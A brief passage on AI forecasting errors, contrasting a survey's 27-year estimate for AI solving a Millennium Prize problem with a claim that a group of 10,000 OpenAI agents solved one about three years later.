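Some forecasts are wrong whether or not a group of agents counts as one system. The same survey put AI that could solve long-standing mathematical problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away. OpenAI's group of 10,000 agents solved one about three years later.
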